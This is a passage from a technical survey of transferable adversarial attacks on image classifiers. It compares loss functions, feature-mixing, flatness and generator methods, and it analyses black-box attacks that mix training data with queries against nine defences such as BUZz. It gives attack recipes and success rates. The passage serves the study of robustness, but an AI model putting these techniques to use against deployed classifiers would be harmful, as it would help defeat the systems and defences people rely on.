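The bracket contains a weighted average of the rival classes' gradients, minus the target class's gradient, so descending this loss raises the target's logit and lowers the rivals' logits. The factor in front is 0.5 when the substitute gives the target class a probability of 50%, 0.01 at 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. With the logit loss, the gradient is $-\nabla_x Z_t$, which has no such factor. Zhao, Liu and Larson conclude that the logit attack can keep improving after the cross-entropy attack has stalled.

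### Is the shrinking gradient the whole explanation?

The attacks in that comparison don't use the size of the gradient. A sign step always moves each pixel by $\eta$, since $\operatorname{sign}(0.01\,g) = \operatorname{sign}(g)$. The momentum method also divides each gradient by its own size before adding it to the running total, so the factor $1-p_t$ cancels out and can't shorten the steps. For the same reason, Po+Trip's larger gradients can't have made its steps too long, although Zhao, Liu and Larson give this as the explanation for its poor results.

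The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction, because cross-entropy includes the rival classes. The weights on the rivals add up to 1, and most of the weight falls on the rival the substitute ranks highest. With only two rivals, at logits of 5 and 3, the first would get 88% of the weight. Much of a cross-entropy attack therefore goes into pushing down one or two classes, which is partly wasted if the target model ranks other classes just behind the target class.

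Two of Zhao, Liu and Larson's results fit this explanation. First, the Carlini–Wagner loss, which has no shrinking factor but pushes down the strongest rival class, consistently did worse than the logit loss. They suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's logit. Second, they varied how highly the classifier ranked the target class on the clean image. Cross-entropy beat the logit loss by 89.9% to 83.8% when the target was the runner-up, but lost by 25.1% to 52.8% when the target was ranked last. When the target is the runner-up, its main rival is probably the true class on every model, so pushing that class down helps the attack on all of them.

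*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) proposes a remedy that keeps cross-entropy but divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. This keeps $p_t$ further from 1 and spreads the weight over more rival classes. With a constant of 5, the weights in the example become 60% and 40%. Sign steps ignore the gradient's size, so any improvement is more likely to come from the more even weights than from the change in $p_t$.

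Size can still matter. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_t$ rounds to exactly 1 once the other classes' combined probability falls below about 3 in 100 million. The target class's term then disappears from the cross-entropy gradient, and the attack only lowers the other classes' logits. Size also matters when a loss has two terms. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a term that rewards similar features in the whole image and in a random crop of it. This term helped less with the logit loss, which can grow without limit and outweigh the bounded similarity score.

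### Features inside the substitute

Other attacks target the substitute's internal layers, because different networks are thought to share more there than at the output. In the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), a widely used untargeted method, the attacker makes many copies of the image, masks random parts of each, and averages the gradient of the output with respect to one layer's features across the copies. The attacker uses this average to identify the features that support the true class, then perturbs the image to suppress them.

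In their 2022 comparison of 23 untargeted attacks, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks of this kind worked best when they used a middle block of ResNet-50 and much worse when they used the last block. They suggest that early layers capture simple features such as colour and texture, while the last layers are too specific to one model.

A targeted attack may rely on a few features that the target model ignores. Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, try to prevent this with a method called Clean Feature Mixup (CFM). They first run a batch of clean images through the substitute and store the features from its deeper layers. At each attack step, they mix some of these into the features of the altered image:

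$$f_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\odot f_i + \alpha_i \odot f^{\,c}_{s_i}.$$

Here $f_i$ denotes the altered image's features at one layer, $f^{\,c}_{s_i}$ the stored features of a randomly chosen clean image from the batch, and $\odot$ entry-by-entry multiplication. The mixing ratio $\alpha_i$ is random and differs between channels (the separate feature maps within a layer). Each layer mixes features only some of the time, because mixing at every layer at once would disrupt the network too much.

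Stored features from the same image pull the prediction back towards the true class, while those from another image usually pull it towards a wrong class other than the target. To reach the target class despite this interference, the perturbation has to use a wider range of features. The method needs only one extra pass through the network, to store the clean features.

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, CFM reached the target class on 54.2% of images with VGG-16 and 21.6% with ViT, compared with 22.8% and 2.4% for the logit attack. Both use the logit loss, so CFM's feature mixing probably accounts for much of the gain.

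### Flat regions of the loss

Suppose that the target model's loss is a slightly distorted version of the substitute's. An altered image on a narrow peak of the substitute's loss may then miss the corresponding peak on the target model, while one on a broad plateau is still likely to have a high loss. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) uses this idea in a method called RAP. In its untargeted form, the attack solves

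$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} J(x'+n,\,y).$$

The inner step looks for the nearby point where the attack works worst, and the outer step raises the loss there. This should produce an image whose whole neighbourhood fools the substitute, but it takes a lot of computation. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) gives the figure as 400 outer steps with 8 inner steps each. It proposes PGN, which needs less computation and penalises large gradients near the altered image. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) describes a later method, MEF, which samples the neighbourhood and reuses gradients between the outer and inner steps.

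Untargeted success in Wang and colleagues' benchmark was:

| Method | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum (MIM) | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| RAP | 87.8% | 23.8% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 46.3% |
| PGN | 88.7% | 50.1% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% |

Flatness may not be the only cause of these gains, because PGN and MEF also combine gradients from several nearby points. GRA averages gradients from nearby points without explicitly searching for a flat region, and it came within about 4 percentage points of PGN on both networks.

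### Generators and the M3D method

In the attacks so far, the attacker runs a new search for every image. In a generator attack, the attacker first trains a network that can then alter any clean image in a single pass. The best-known targeted version, Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), needs a separate generator for each target class, so covering all of ImageNet would take 1,000 generators.

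Zhao, Liu and Larson compared TTP with their logit attack, which needs no training. With a single ResNet-50 as the substitute and VGG-16 as the target model, TTP succeeded 78.6% of the time and the logit attack 72.5%. With four ResNets as substitutes, the logit attack did better, at 97.7% against 89.6% for TTP. When they halved the perturbation budget to 8, still with four substitutes, the gap widened to 87.0% against 66.2%. They think TTP relies on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, which a small budget doesn't allow.

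A newer generator attack starts from a mathematical bound on how often a targeted attack fails. Zhao, Chu and colleagues, in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, consider the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all classifiers that do the task well, including the target model $h_b$ and the substitute $h_s$. They write $f_t$ for a rule that assigns the target class to every image, and $\mathcal{E}(h,h')$ for how much two classifiers disagree on adversarial examples. With probability $1-\delta$,

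$$\mathcal{E}_Q(h_b,f_t)\;\le\;\hat{\mathcal{E}}_Z(h_s,f_t)\;+\;\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\hat{\mathcal{E}}_Z(h,h')\;+\;\Omega.$$

The attack's failure rate on the target model is at most its failure rate on the substitute, plus the largest disagreement between any two good classifiers on the altered images, plus a small correction $\Omega$. The correction is needed because the attacker measures the hatted terms on a sample $Z$, while the left side refers to the whole distribution $Q$. The proof starts from the fact that the target model's distance from the target label is at most the substitute's distance from it plus the distance between the two models. The attacker can't measure the distance between the models, so the bound replaces it with the worst case over all good classifiers.

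For example, if an attack fails on the substitute for 2% of images, and no two good classifiers disagree on more than 10% of the altered images, it fails on the target model for at most about 12%. But $\mathcal{H}$ includes every network that is accurate on clean images, and such networks can disagree about almost any altered image, so the bound can exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

The training method, Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy (M3D), tries to reduce both main terms. It uses two substitutes with the same architecture and alternates between two updates:

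1. Train the two substitutes to disagree as much as possible on the generator's images while still classifying clean images correctly.
2. Train the generator to make both substitutes output the target class and agree with each other.

Two networks only roughly approximate every possible pair, so the bound doesn't guarantee that M3D will work. The evidence that it works comes from experiments on ImageNet with a budget of 16. Examples crafted on VGG-19 and tested on ResNet-152 reached the target class 68.4% of the time with M3D and 27.2% with TTP. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and VGG-19 as the target model, the success rate was 71.3% with one fixed substitute, 76.9% with two trainable ones, and 92.4% after adding the disagreement term.

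M3D and TTP caused errors at similar rates, so M3D's advantage comes almost entirely from directing more of those errors to the target class. Most other methods are designed to make a perturbation work on more models, which could raise both the error rate and the share of errors that match the target class.

### Target models with different labels

All these results come from substitutes that were trained on the target model's classes. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, removed this advantage. They built two sets of 15 broad classes from ImageNet, with no class in common, and trained the substitutes on one set and the target models on the other. The attacker can't aim for a class that the substitute doesn't have, so they used a proxy:

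1. Submit ordinary images from the substitute's classes to the target model and record the labels.
2. Find a class whose images the target model often labels as the desired target class. For example, it might label many lizards as snakes.
3. Craft a targeted attack towards this proxy class on the substitute, and submit the result to the target model.

They compared a momentum attack on the output layer with the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA). For FDA, the attacker trains small classifiers to recognise the proxy class from the substitute's internal features, then changes the image until they do. Both attacks used ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 together as substitutes, a budget of 16 and 10 steps. The table shows averages over six target models, for images that each model had first classified correctly:

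| Target class | Proxy class | Momentum: any error | Momentum: target class | FDA: any error | FDA: target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two dog classes | Spaniel | 27.6% | 13.8% | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 26.3% | 6.2% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Snake | Lizard | 31.6% | 12.3% | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Beetle | Insect | 29.6% | 8.1% | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 25.2% | 1.1% | 59.9% | 2.1% |

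FDA caused a high error rate with both good and poor proxies, but most of the errors landed on the target class with a good proxy and almost none did with a poor one. The target models had often labelled boats as large vehicles too, so a strong match on clean images doesn't guarantee that the attack will work. The starting image also matters. Attacks aimed at "snake" succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images.

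The method also worked with far more classes. Inkawhich and colleagues used ImageNet substitutes to attack classifiers trained on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of place. They tested 20 pairs of classes that had looked promising on clean images. When FDA aimed for "mountain tent", the target models labelled 59.5% of images "campsite", but when it aimed for "geyser", they labelled only 6.6% "hot spring". The models' error rates in the two cases were 88.9% and 83.7%. Targeted transfer therefore doesn't require a shared label set, but the attacker can reach only classes that have a suitable proxy among the substitute's classes.

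### Both goals in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues published their benchmark in February 2026. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with ResNet-50 as the default substitute, a budget of 16, and 10 steps for untargeted attacks or 300 for targeted ones. They tested a few methods for both goals, including L2T and OPS, which combines random transformations with small random perturbations of the altered image. The success rates on the seven undefended networks other than the substitute were:

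| Target model | OPS, untargeted | OPS, targeted | L2T, untargeted | L2T, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 19.7% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 98.6% | 26.0% | 94.2% | 88.6% |
| Inception v3 | 98.7% | 27.3% | 90.7% | 79.4% |
| ViT | 90.6% | 13.0% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| PiT | 95.3% | 20.8% | 80.6% | 75.3% |
| Visformer | 97.1% | 34.3% | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| Swin | 96.3% | 24.8% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
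| Average | 96.5% | 23.7% | 85.5% | 77.6% |

L2T has almost closed the gap between targeted and untargeted success on several networks, though its targeted version took 30 times as many steps as its untargeted one. On Visformer, its separately crafted targeted examples succeeded more often than its untargeted ones. OPS is the best untargeted attack in the benchmark but a mediocre targeted one, so untargeted results are a poor guide to choosing a targeted attack. The gap between the best targeted and best untargeted attacks is still 19 percentage points on average and 49 points on ViT.

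The same seven networks give these averages for the best method of each type:

| What the method changes | Best untargeted | Best targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | OPS, 96.5% | L2T, 77.6% |
| Objectives, mostly on features | BFA, 80.7% | CFM, 47.6% |
| Gradients and flatness | MEF, 86.7% | Not tested |
| Generators | LTP, 87.5% | M3D, 61.9% |

Wang and colleagues' results go against their conclusion that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat those designed for untargeted ones. L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, averaged 77.6% targeted success, compared with 54.0% for Everywhere Attack, the targeted method they call the state of the art. The other three transformation methods designed for targeted attacks averaged less than OPS did.

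Absolute success rates also depend heavily on the setup. Zhao, Liu and Larson's logit attack reached 62.7% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, and *Logit Margin Matters* reports 62.4% from a repeat of the experiment. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack of the same name with the same perturbation budget and number of steps reached 22.8%. They resized the images to 224 by 224 pixels, used a slightly smaller step, and may have used different network weights or left out some of the transformations. The difference of 40 percentage points is larger than the differences between most of the methods.

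### Faults in comparing attacks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found two common faults in how researchers test new attacks. The first is to combine the new attack with an older one, then compare the combination with the older attack alone. For example, the paper that introduced Admix compared Admix plus SI with SI. If the combination wins, that shows that Admix adds something to SI, but not that Admix is better than SI. Readers can easily confuse the two claims when the methods follow similar ideas. Of the papers behind the 23 attacks in the study, 13 included no direct comparison with another attack of the same type, although a few of these attacks were the first of their type.

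The second fault is giving the new attack more computation. Admix, SI and variance tuning (VT) average the gradient over several random copies of the image at each step, but the papers introducing them used only one copy for DI and TI, the attacks they compared against. More copies improved every method the researchers tested, so giving the newer attack more copies favours it.

When they gave every method five copies, the oldest came out ahead. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and a budget of 16, untargeted success on 5,000 images was:

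| Method | Year | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 2019 | 69.8% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 36.9% |
| TI | 2019 | 63.0% | 96.9% | 96.1% | 34.5% |
| SI | 2020 | 61.8% | 93.8% | 85.6% | 29.5% |
| VT | 2021 | 67.1% | 95.4% | 92.5% | 35.9% |
| Admix | 2021 | 53.4% | 86.7% | 83.5% | 26.5% |

DI ranked first on all four networks and Admix last. The researchers attribute this ranking to the variety of images each method produces, which they estimated from how much the method changed the substitute's highest logit. DI changed it by far the most. Admix lowered it, which suggests that the added image partly hides the original object.

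Unequal numbers of copies may also explain part of the 2026 ranking, in which Admix beat DI on all seven undefended networks other than the substitute. On Inception v3, Admix reached 67.7% and DI 57.1%, but DEM, a version of DI that averages over several resized copies, reached 91.0%. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use and compare each method with others of its type.

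Changes made under the same $L_\infty$ budget can differ in how visible they are. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured the distortion each attack caused at a budget of 16. By their figures, the momentum method's changes had about twice the mean squared size of plain PGD's, so part of its advantage may come from changing the image more. DI's changes were only about 3% larger than PGD's, yet DI raised success on Inception v3 from 43.6% to 69.8%.

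## What does an attacker gain by combining training data with queries?

In these comparisons, the attacker takes a ready-made substitute and improves the way they craft examples on it. An attacker who can query the target model can also improve the substitute. Papernot and colleagues did so with a seed set of only 150 images. Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker the target model's entire training set as well, and called the result a *mixed black-box attack*. They distinguish three attackers, none of whom sees more than the target model's labels:

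- In a *pure* attack, the attacker has the training images with their original labels and makes no queries. The substitute is therefore the same whatever defence the target model uses.
- In a *query-only* attack (they call it oracle-based), the attacker has a handful of images and relies on the target model for labels, as Papernot and colleagues did.
- In a *mixed* attack, the attacker has the whole training set and unlimited queries. They discard the original labels, ask the target model for new ones, and enlarge the set by Jacobian-based augmentation.

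Later papers often call the mixed attack *adaptive*. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that Papernot and colleagues' version uses 0.3% of the training data, while the adaptive version uses 1% to 100%. Using the full CIFAR-10 training set results in the 400,000 queries calculated earlier, although another passage in Mahmood and colleagues' paper gives the size of the enlarged set as 1.6 million images.

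### Where the three attacks fit among black-box attacks

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks by what the attacker knows and can do. Their taxonomy has four dimensions:

- whether the attacker can query the target model before submitting the final input;
- whether the target model returns a label, the top few scores or all scores;
- how far the attacker's data overlap with the target model's (not at all, partly or completely);
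- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

"Complete overlap" includes new data from the same distribution, so 150 digits from the MNIST test set qualify. The three attacks differ in only two of the four dimensions:

| Attack | Queries | Overlap of data | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | None | Complete | Sufficient |
| Query-only | Labels | Complete | Insufficient |
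| Mixed | Labels | Complete | Sufficient |

Suya and colleagues classify Papernot and colleagues' attack as query-only. They list no mixed attack. The only methods they found that combine access to training data with queries train a generator to help estimate the target model's gradient.

They also warn against comparing attacks that assume different access, because the attacker with more access should do better. A comparison of pure and mixed attacks therefore measures the value of the queries more than the quality of either method.

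### What queries add against undefended networks

Mahmood and colleagues tested both attacks on two target models: a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The substitute was always the same small network, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones before the output. For each target model, they attacked the first 1,000 test images it classified correctly and chose target classes at random.

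On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, FGSM had a budget of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST. The settings for the ten-step attacks appear to add up to the same totals. The researchers also used the Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD, a variant that adds an $L_1$ penalty on the size of the change. Each cell gives the success rate of the pure attack, then that of the mixed attack:

| Algorithm | Fashion-MNIST, untargeted | Fashion-MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
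|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57% → 83% | 13% → 33% | 56% → 67% | 10% → 12% |
| BIM | 64% → 89% | 11% → 50% | 55% → 62% | 8% → 14% |
| PGD | 63% → 90% | 12% → 50% | 55% → 62% | 8% → 12% |
| MIM | 65% → 90% | 18% → 57% | 62% → 72% | 15% → 19% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9% → 5% | 1% → 3% | 8% → 2% | 2% → 1% |
| EAD | 10% → 7% | 1% → 2% | 8% → 2% | 2% → 1% |

With MIM, the strongest algorithm, adding queries raised untargeted success by 25 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 10 points on CIFAR-10. Targeted success rose by 39 points on Fashion-MNIST and 4 points on CIFAR-10. The pure attack left about the same room for improvement on both datasets, so a ceiling on success can't explain the smaller gains on CIFAR-10.

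The experiments don't isolate the cause, but several differences favour the attacker on Fashion-MNIST. Greyscale images of clothing are simpler than colour photographs, so a small substitute can probably copy the target model more closely. The VGG-16 is also a plain convolutional network like the substitute, while the ResNet-56 is much deeper and has shortcut connections between layers.

The augmentation step may matter too. It moved every pixel by 0.1 on both datasets, which is within the Fashion-MNIST budget of 0.15 but twice the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.05. The attacker therefore collected Fashion-MNIST labels in the region where the adversarial examples would later lie, while on CIFAR-10 even the first augmented images were outside that region.

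Most of what the attacker learns from an undefended network probably comes from these augmented images. A trained network labels nearly all of its own training images correctly, so querying it with those images returns almost the same labels the attacker already had. But the mixed substitute also trains on eight times as many images, so some of the gain may come from the extra images rather than the target model's labels. A pure attack in which the substitute labels its own augmented images would separate the two effects, but Mahmood and colleagues did not include one.

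On Fashion-MNIST, queries also seem to have helped the attacker reach a particular wrong label. MIM's targeted success rate was 28% of its untargeted rate in the pure attack and 63% in the mixed attack. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was about a quarter in both attacks. When an augmented image crosses one of the target model's boundaries, its new label identifies the class on the other side, which is the information a targeted attack needs.

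### The BUZz defence

These experiments tested a defence called BUZz, short for "buffer zones". The defender trains several networks on differently transformed copies of the data and accepts a label only if all the networks agree. Otherwise the system returns a *null label*, written $\bot$, which marks the input as adversarial. Inputs that get a null label form a buffer between the classes, and an attacker has to push an image all the way across it.

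Network $j$ receives the image

$$r_j(A_j x + b_j),$$

where the matrix $A_j$ and the offset $b_j$ are random but fixed, and $r_j$ resizes the result. The defender keeps $A_j$ and $b_j$ secret, much like a cryptographic key, while the attacker may know the general design. Since resizing is a linear operation, an added perturbation $\eta$ changes the network's input by

$$r_j(A_j(x+\eta)+b_j) - r_j(A_j x+b_j) = r_j(A_j \eta).$$

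One perturbation thus becomes a different perturbation for each network, which makes it harder to fool them all in the same way.

This argument is weaker for CIFAR-10. Random matrices reduced accuracy too much there, so the researchers left $A_j$ as the identity and only added random offsets to 35% of pixel positions. Every network therefore receives the same perturbation, resized to between 32 by 32 and 104 by 104 pixels. The networks still differ because they learned from differently offset images. But an attacker could use the Diverse Inputs method to craft perturbations that still work after resizing, which none of the six algorithms in the study does.

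With two, four or eight networks (BUZz-2, BUZz-4 and BUZz-8), MIM had these success rates:

| Target model | Clean accuracy | Untargeted, pure | Untargeted, mixed | Targeted, pure | Targeted, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 93% | 62% | 72% | 15% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, BUZz-2 | 85% | 30% | 32% | 7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, BUZz-4 | 81% | 16% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, BUZz-8 | 76% | 10% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
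| Fashion-MNIST, undefended | 94% | 65% | 90% | 18% | 57% |
| Fashion-MNIST, BUZz-2 | 85% | 22% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, BUZz-4 | 83% | 15% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, BUZz-8 | 77% | 10% | 8% | 1% | 1% |

An attack succeeds here only if the system gives a wrong label other than $\bot$. An attacker who makes the system reject every image therefore has a success rate of zero, even though the system no longer classifies anything. Rejection also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, because the networks sometimes disagree about those too.

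The researchers also tried a version that needs less computation. It uses a single network and returns $\bot$ whenever the highest score is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, the mixed attack with MIM succeeded on 11% of CIFAR-10 images but on 48% of Fashion-MNIST images. Many of the network's wrong answers on Fashion-MNIST evidently had very high scores.

### When queries make the attack weaker

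The pure attack sometimes beat the mixed one in Mahmood and colleagues' results, although they say it is "always equal to or weaker than" the mixed attack. Against undefended networks, this happened only with the Carlini–Wagner method and EAD, whose adversarial examples rarely transferred. With both methods, the pure attack did better on CIFAR-10 for both targeted and untargeted attacks, and on Fashion-MNIST for untargeted attacks. The exceptions for BUZz matter more, because the researchers report 7% as the success rate of the strongest black-box attacker against BUZz-8 on CIFAR-10, but the pure attack reached 10%.

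With 1,000 images, a gap of three points is only a little larger than sampling error usually produces. However, the other algorithms show the same pattern. In untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks on BUZz-4 and BUZz-8 using FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM, the pure attack did better in seven of eight cases and equally well in the other. Ordinary mistakes by the defence don't explain the reversal, because the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes very small changes, succeeded 0% of the time against BUZz-8 under both kinds of access.

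Null labels are a likely explanation. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin explain in a follow-up study, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), that they drop every image with a null label ($\bot$) from the substitute's training set. If the substitute had an eleventh class for $\bot$, an untargeted attack could push images into that class, and the real system would reject them. An attacker could rewrite the attack to avoid $\bot$, but the researchers leave open whether this would help.

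The mixed attack loses the most useful images this way. Networks are most likely to disagree near the boundaries between classes, where the augmented images tend to lie and where a substitute most needs labels. The pure attacker keeps all 50,000 images with correct labels. Adding networks produces more disagreement, which is consistent with the mixed attack's advantage in untargeted success shrinking from BUZz-2 to BUZz-8 on both datasets. This explanation is an inference, because neither paper reports how many images received a null label.

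The mixed attacker has the strongest access of the three, with both the training set and unlimited queries, but the mixed attack is only one way to use it. The same attacker can also run the pure attack, or train both substitutes and submit the examples that work. They could also keep the original labels for training images that the target classifies as $\bot$. To show how well a system resists this attacker, a defender should report the attacker's best result across all these methods, which is at least 10% for BUZz-8 on CIFAR-10.

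Mahmood and colleagues attacked BUZz using a single ordinary network as the substitute, because the attacker doesn't know the secret transformations. They note that an attacker could instead train several networks, each with random transformations, and craft examples that fool all of them. They expect BUZz to withstand this more direct attack but left testing it for future work.

### How much training data the attacker needs

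In the follow-up study, Mahmood and colleagues repeated the mixed attack with 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training data. Suya and colleagues later called for more experiments of this kind, because few papers report how an attack's success depends on the amount of data. Against undefended networks, the success rates with MIM were:

| Attacker's access | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | Fashion-MNIST, untargeted | Fashion-MNIST, targeted |
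|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of data, with queries | 20.7% | 2.4% | 52.5% | 12.4% |
| 25% of data, with queries | 40.3% | 9.0% | 86.5% | 46.2% |
| 50% of data, with queries | 57.4% | 17.4% | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| 75% of data, with queries | 60.8% | 17.8% | 88.6% | 57.7% |
| 100% of data, with queries | 74.1% | 22.3% | 88.9% | 54.0% |
| 100% of data, no queries | 61.6% | 14.7% | 64.9% | 18.3% |

On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker with queries and a quarter of the data did much better than one with all the data and no queries. Adding more than a quarter of the data did little to improve untargeted success. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with queries needed about three quarters of the data to match the untargeted success of one with all the data and no queries, but only half to exceed its targeted success.

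The row for 1% comes closest to a query-only attack, since the attacker starts with 500 or 600 images. On CIFAR-10, this attacker had a third of the pure attack's untargeted success, so the training set helped far more than the queries. This agrees with the earlier finding that augmentation from a small seed set works poorly on photographs.

The researchers chose MIM for this comparison because it was the best algorithm against undefended networks, but it is best only when the attacker has plenty of data. With 1% of the Fashion-MNIST data, untargeted FGSM had a 71.0% success rate, beating both MIM (52.5%) and the best pure attack. On CIFAR-10, FGSM beat MIM by about four percentage points with both 1% and 25% of the data. Attacks with many steps probably overfit a substitute trained on few images.

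On Fashion-MNIST, FGSM's success rate rose to 89.2% with a quarter of the training data, then fell steadily to 76.6% with all of it. The gain from more training data therefore depends on the algorithm used to craft the adversarial examples, and a study that tests only one algorithm can miss the strongest attack for some amounts of data.

### Nine defences against the mixed attack

Mahmood and colleagues then ran the same attacks against nine defences, most of which had appeared at major machine-learning conferences. They measured each defence by its gain, the percentage of adversarial examples it withstood minus the percentage an undefended network withstood. The table shows, in percentage points, each defence's gain against untargeted MIM from an attacker with all the training data, and its change in clean accuracy. BUZz uses eight networks. BaRT applies four random transformations on CIFAR-10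 and six on Fashion-MNIST, its best versions against this attack.

| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-10 gain | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST gain | Fashion-MNIST clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz | Requires several networks to agree | +66.7 | −17.1 | +80.9 | −15.8 |
| The Odds are Odd | Adds noise to copies of the input and checks how the logits respond | +31.9 | −21.4 | +2.4 | −18.1 |
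| BaRT | Applies a random series of image transformations | +18.4 | −17.7 | +30.6 | −15.4 |
| Feature Distillation | Compresses the image with a modified form of JPEG | +13.8 | −21.5 | −4.3 | −8.2 |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the image with neural networks | +8.4 | −4.3 | +7.4 | −0.5 |
| Distribution classifier | Classifies the spread of outputs over randomly resized copies | −1.0 | −9.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
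| Error-correcting codes | Gives each class a codeword, which several networks predict | −3.0 | −3.7 | +7.4 | −1.4 |
| ADP | Trains three networks to differ in how they rank the wrong classes | −11.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.3 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Replaces the activation function with a discontinuous one | −12.4 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −0.5 |

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points, which the researchers call marginal. BUZz gained at least 25 points on both datasets, The Odds are Odd only on CIFAR-10, and BaRT only on Fashion-MNIST. Every defence that gained that much lost at least 15 points of clean accuracy. But a large loss of accuracy didn't guarantee protection, as Feature Distillation's results on CIFAR-10 show.

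A defence can reach the 25-point threshold more easily against untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, the targeted MIM attack succeeded against the undefended network 22.3% of the time, so even a perfect defence could not have gained 25 points against it.

Gains can also change because the undefended network did better or worse. The untargeted MIM success rates on CIFAR-10 make this visible:

| Target model | 1% of data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100%, no queries |
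|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20.7% | 40.3% | 57.4% | 60.8% | 74.1% | 61.6% |
| BUZz (eight networks) | 0.7% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| The Odds are Odd | 10.3% | 24.2% | 38.9% | 41.2% | 42.2% | 38.3% |
| BaRT (four transformations) | 26.7% | 47.5% | 53.8% | 54.3% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Feature Distillation | 24.3% | 54.9% | 58.4% | 60.1% | 60.3% | 60.6% |
| ComDefend | 9.8% | 32.5% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
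| Distribution classifier | 20.0% | 51.5% | 69.1% | 73.0% | 75.1% | 60.0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 6.7% | 58.6% | 71.9% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 61.9% |
| ADP | 26.9% | 58.8% | 77.3% | 82.4% | 85.3% | 61.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 22.5% | 66.1% | 81.5% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 61.5% |

When the attacker's share of the training data rose from 75% to 100%, attack success jumped by 13 points against the undefended network but barely changed against most defences. As a result, Feature Distillation's gain over the undefended network rose from 0.7 to 13.8 points, and that of The Odds are Odd from 19.6 to 31.9, although neither defence became harder to attack. The jump may partly reflect chance in training a single substitute. BUZz's gain also grew with the attacker's data, from 20.0 points at 1% to 66.7 at 100%, even though attacks on it succeeded more often.

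ADP and k-Winners-Take-All show the value of queries most clearly. The pure attack fooled both about as often as it fooled the undefended network, so a defender who tested only that attack would conclude that they neither help nor hurt. With queries, the attacker fooled them on 85% to 87% of images, compared with 74% for the undefended network. The researchers attribute the slightly worse result for k-Winners-Take-All to its lower clean accuracy, which they trace to a difference in software. They have no explanation for ADP, whose clean accuracy was higher. The decisions of these two models may be easier for a small substitute to copy.

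The last two columns only partly support the null-label explanation. Queries added 12.5 points against the undefended network, compared with 3.9 against The Odds are Odd and none against BUZz, both of which return null labels. But queries also added almost nothing against BaRT and Feature Distillation, which always return an ordinary label.

The pure-attack figures for those two defences may be too high, which would hide a gain from queries. The pure Carlini–Wagner attack appeared to fool Feature Distillation on 32.5% of images but the undefended network on 7.7%. The mixed version had a success rate of 3.4% against Feature Distillation. The 32.5% therefore probably includes many images that Feature Distillation misclassified without any attack.

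### Limits of the experiments and later uses of queries

Both studies used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, ten classes and one small substitute architecture. Queries might help more with a larger substitute, which might copy the CIFAR-10 networks better. With 1,000 test images, sampling error alone can move a success rate near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction.

Results also vary when the training is repeated. The 2019 paper reports that five runs of each BUZz defence differed by only about 1%, and gives the attacker's best result. For BUZz-2 on CIFAR-10, that result was 32% with the mixed attack and MIM, but the follow-up study obtained 24.8% with the same settings. That is below the pure attack's 30.1%, so it is uncertain which of the two attacks works better against BUZz-2.

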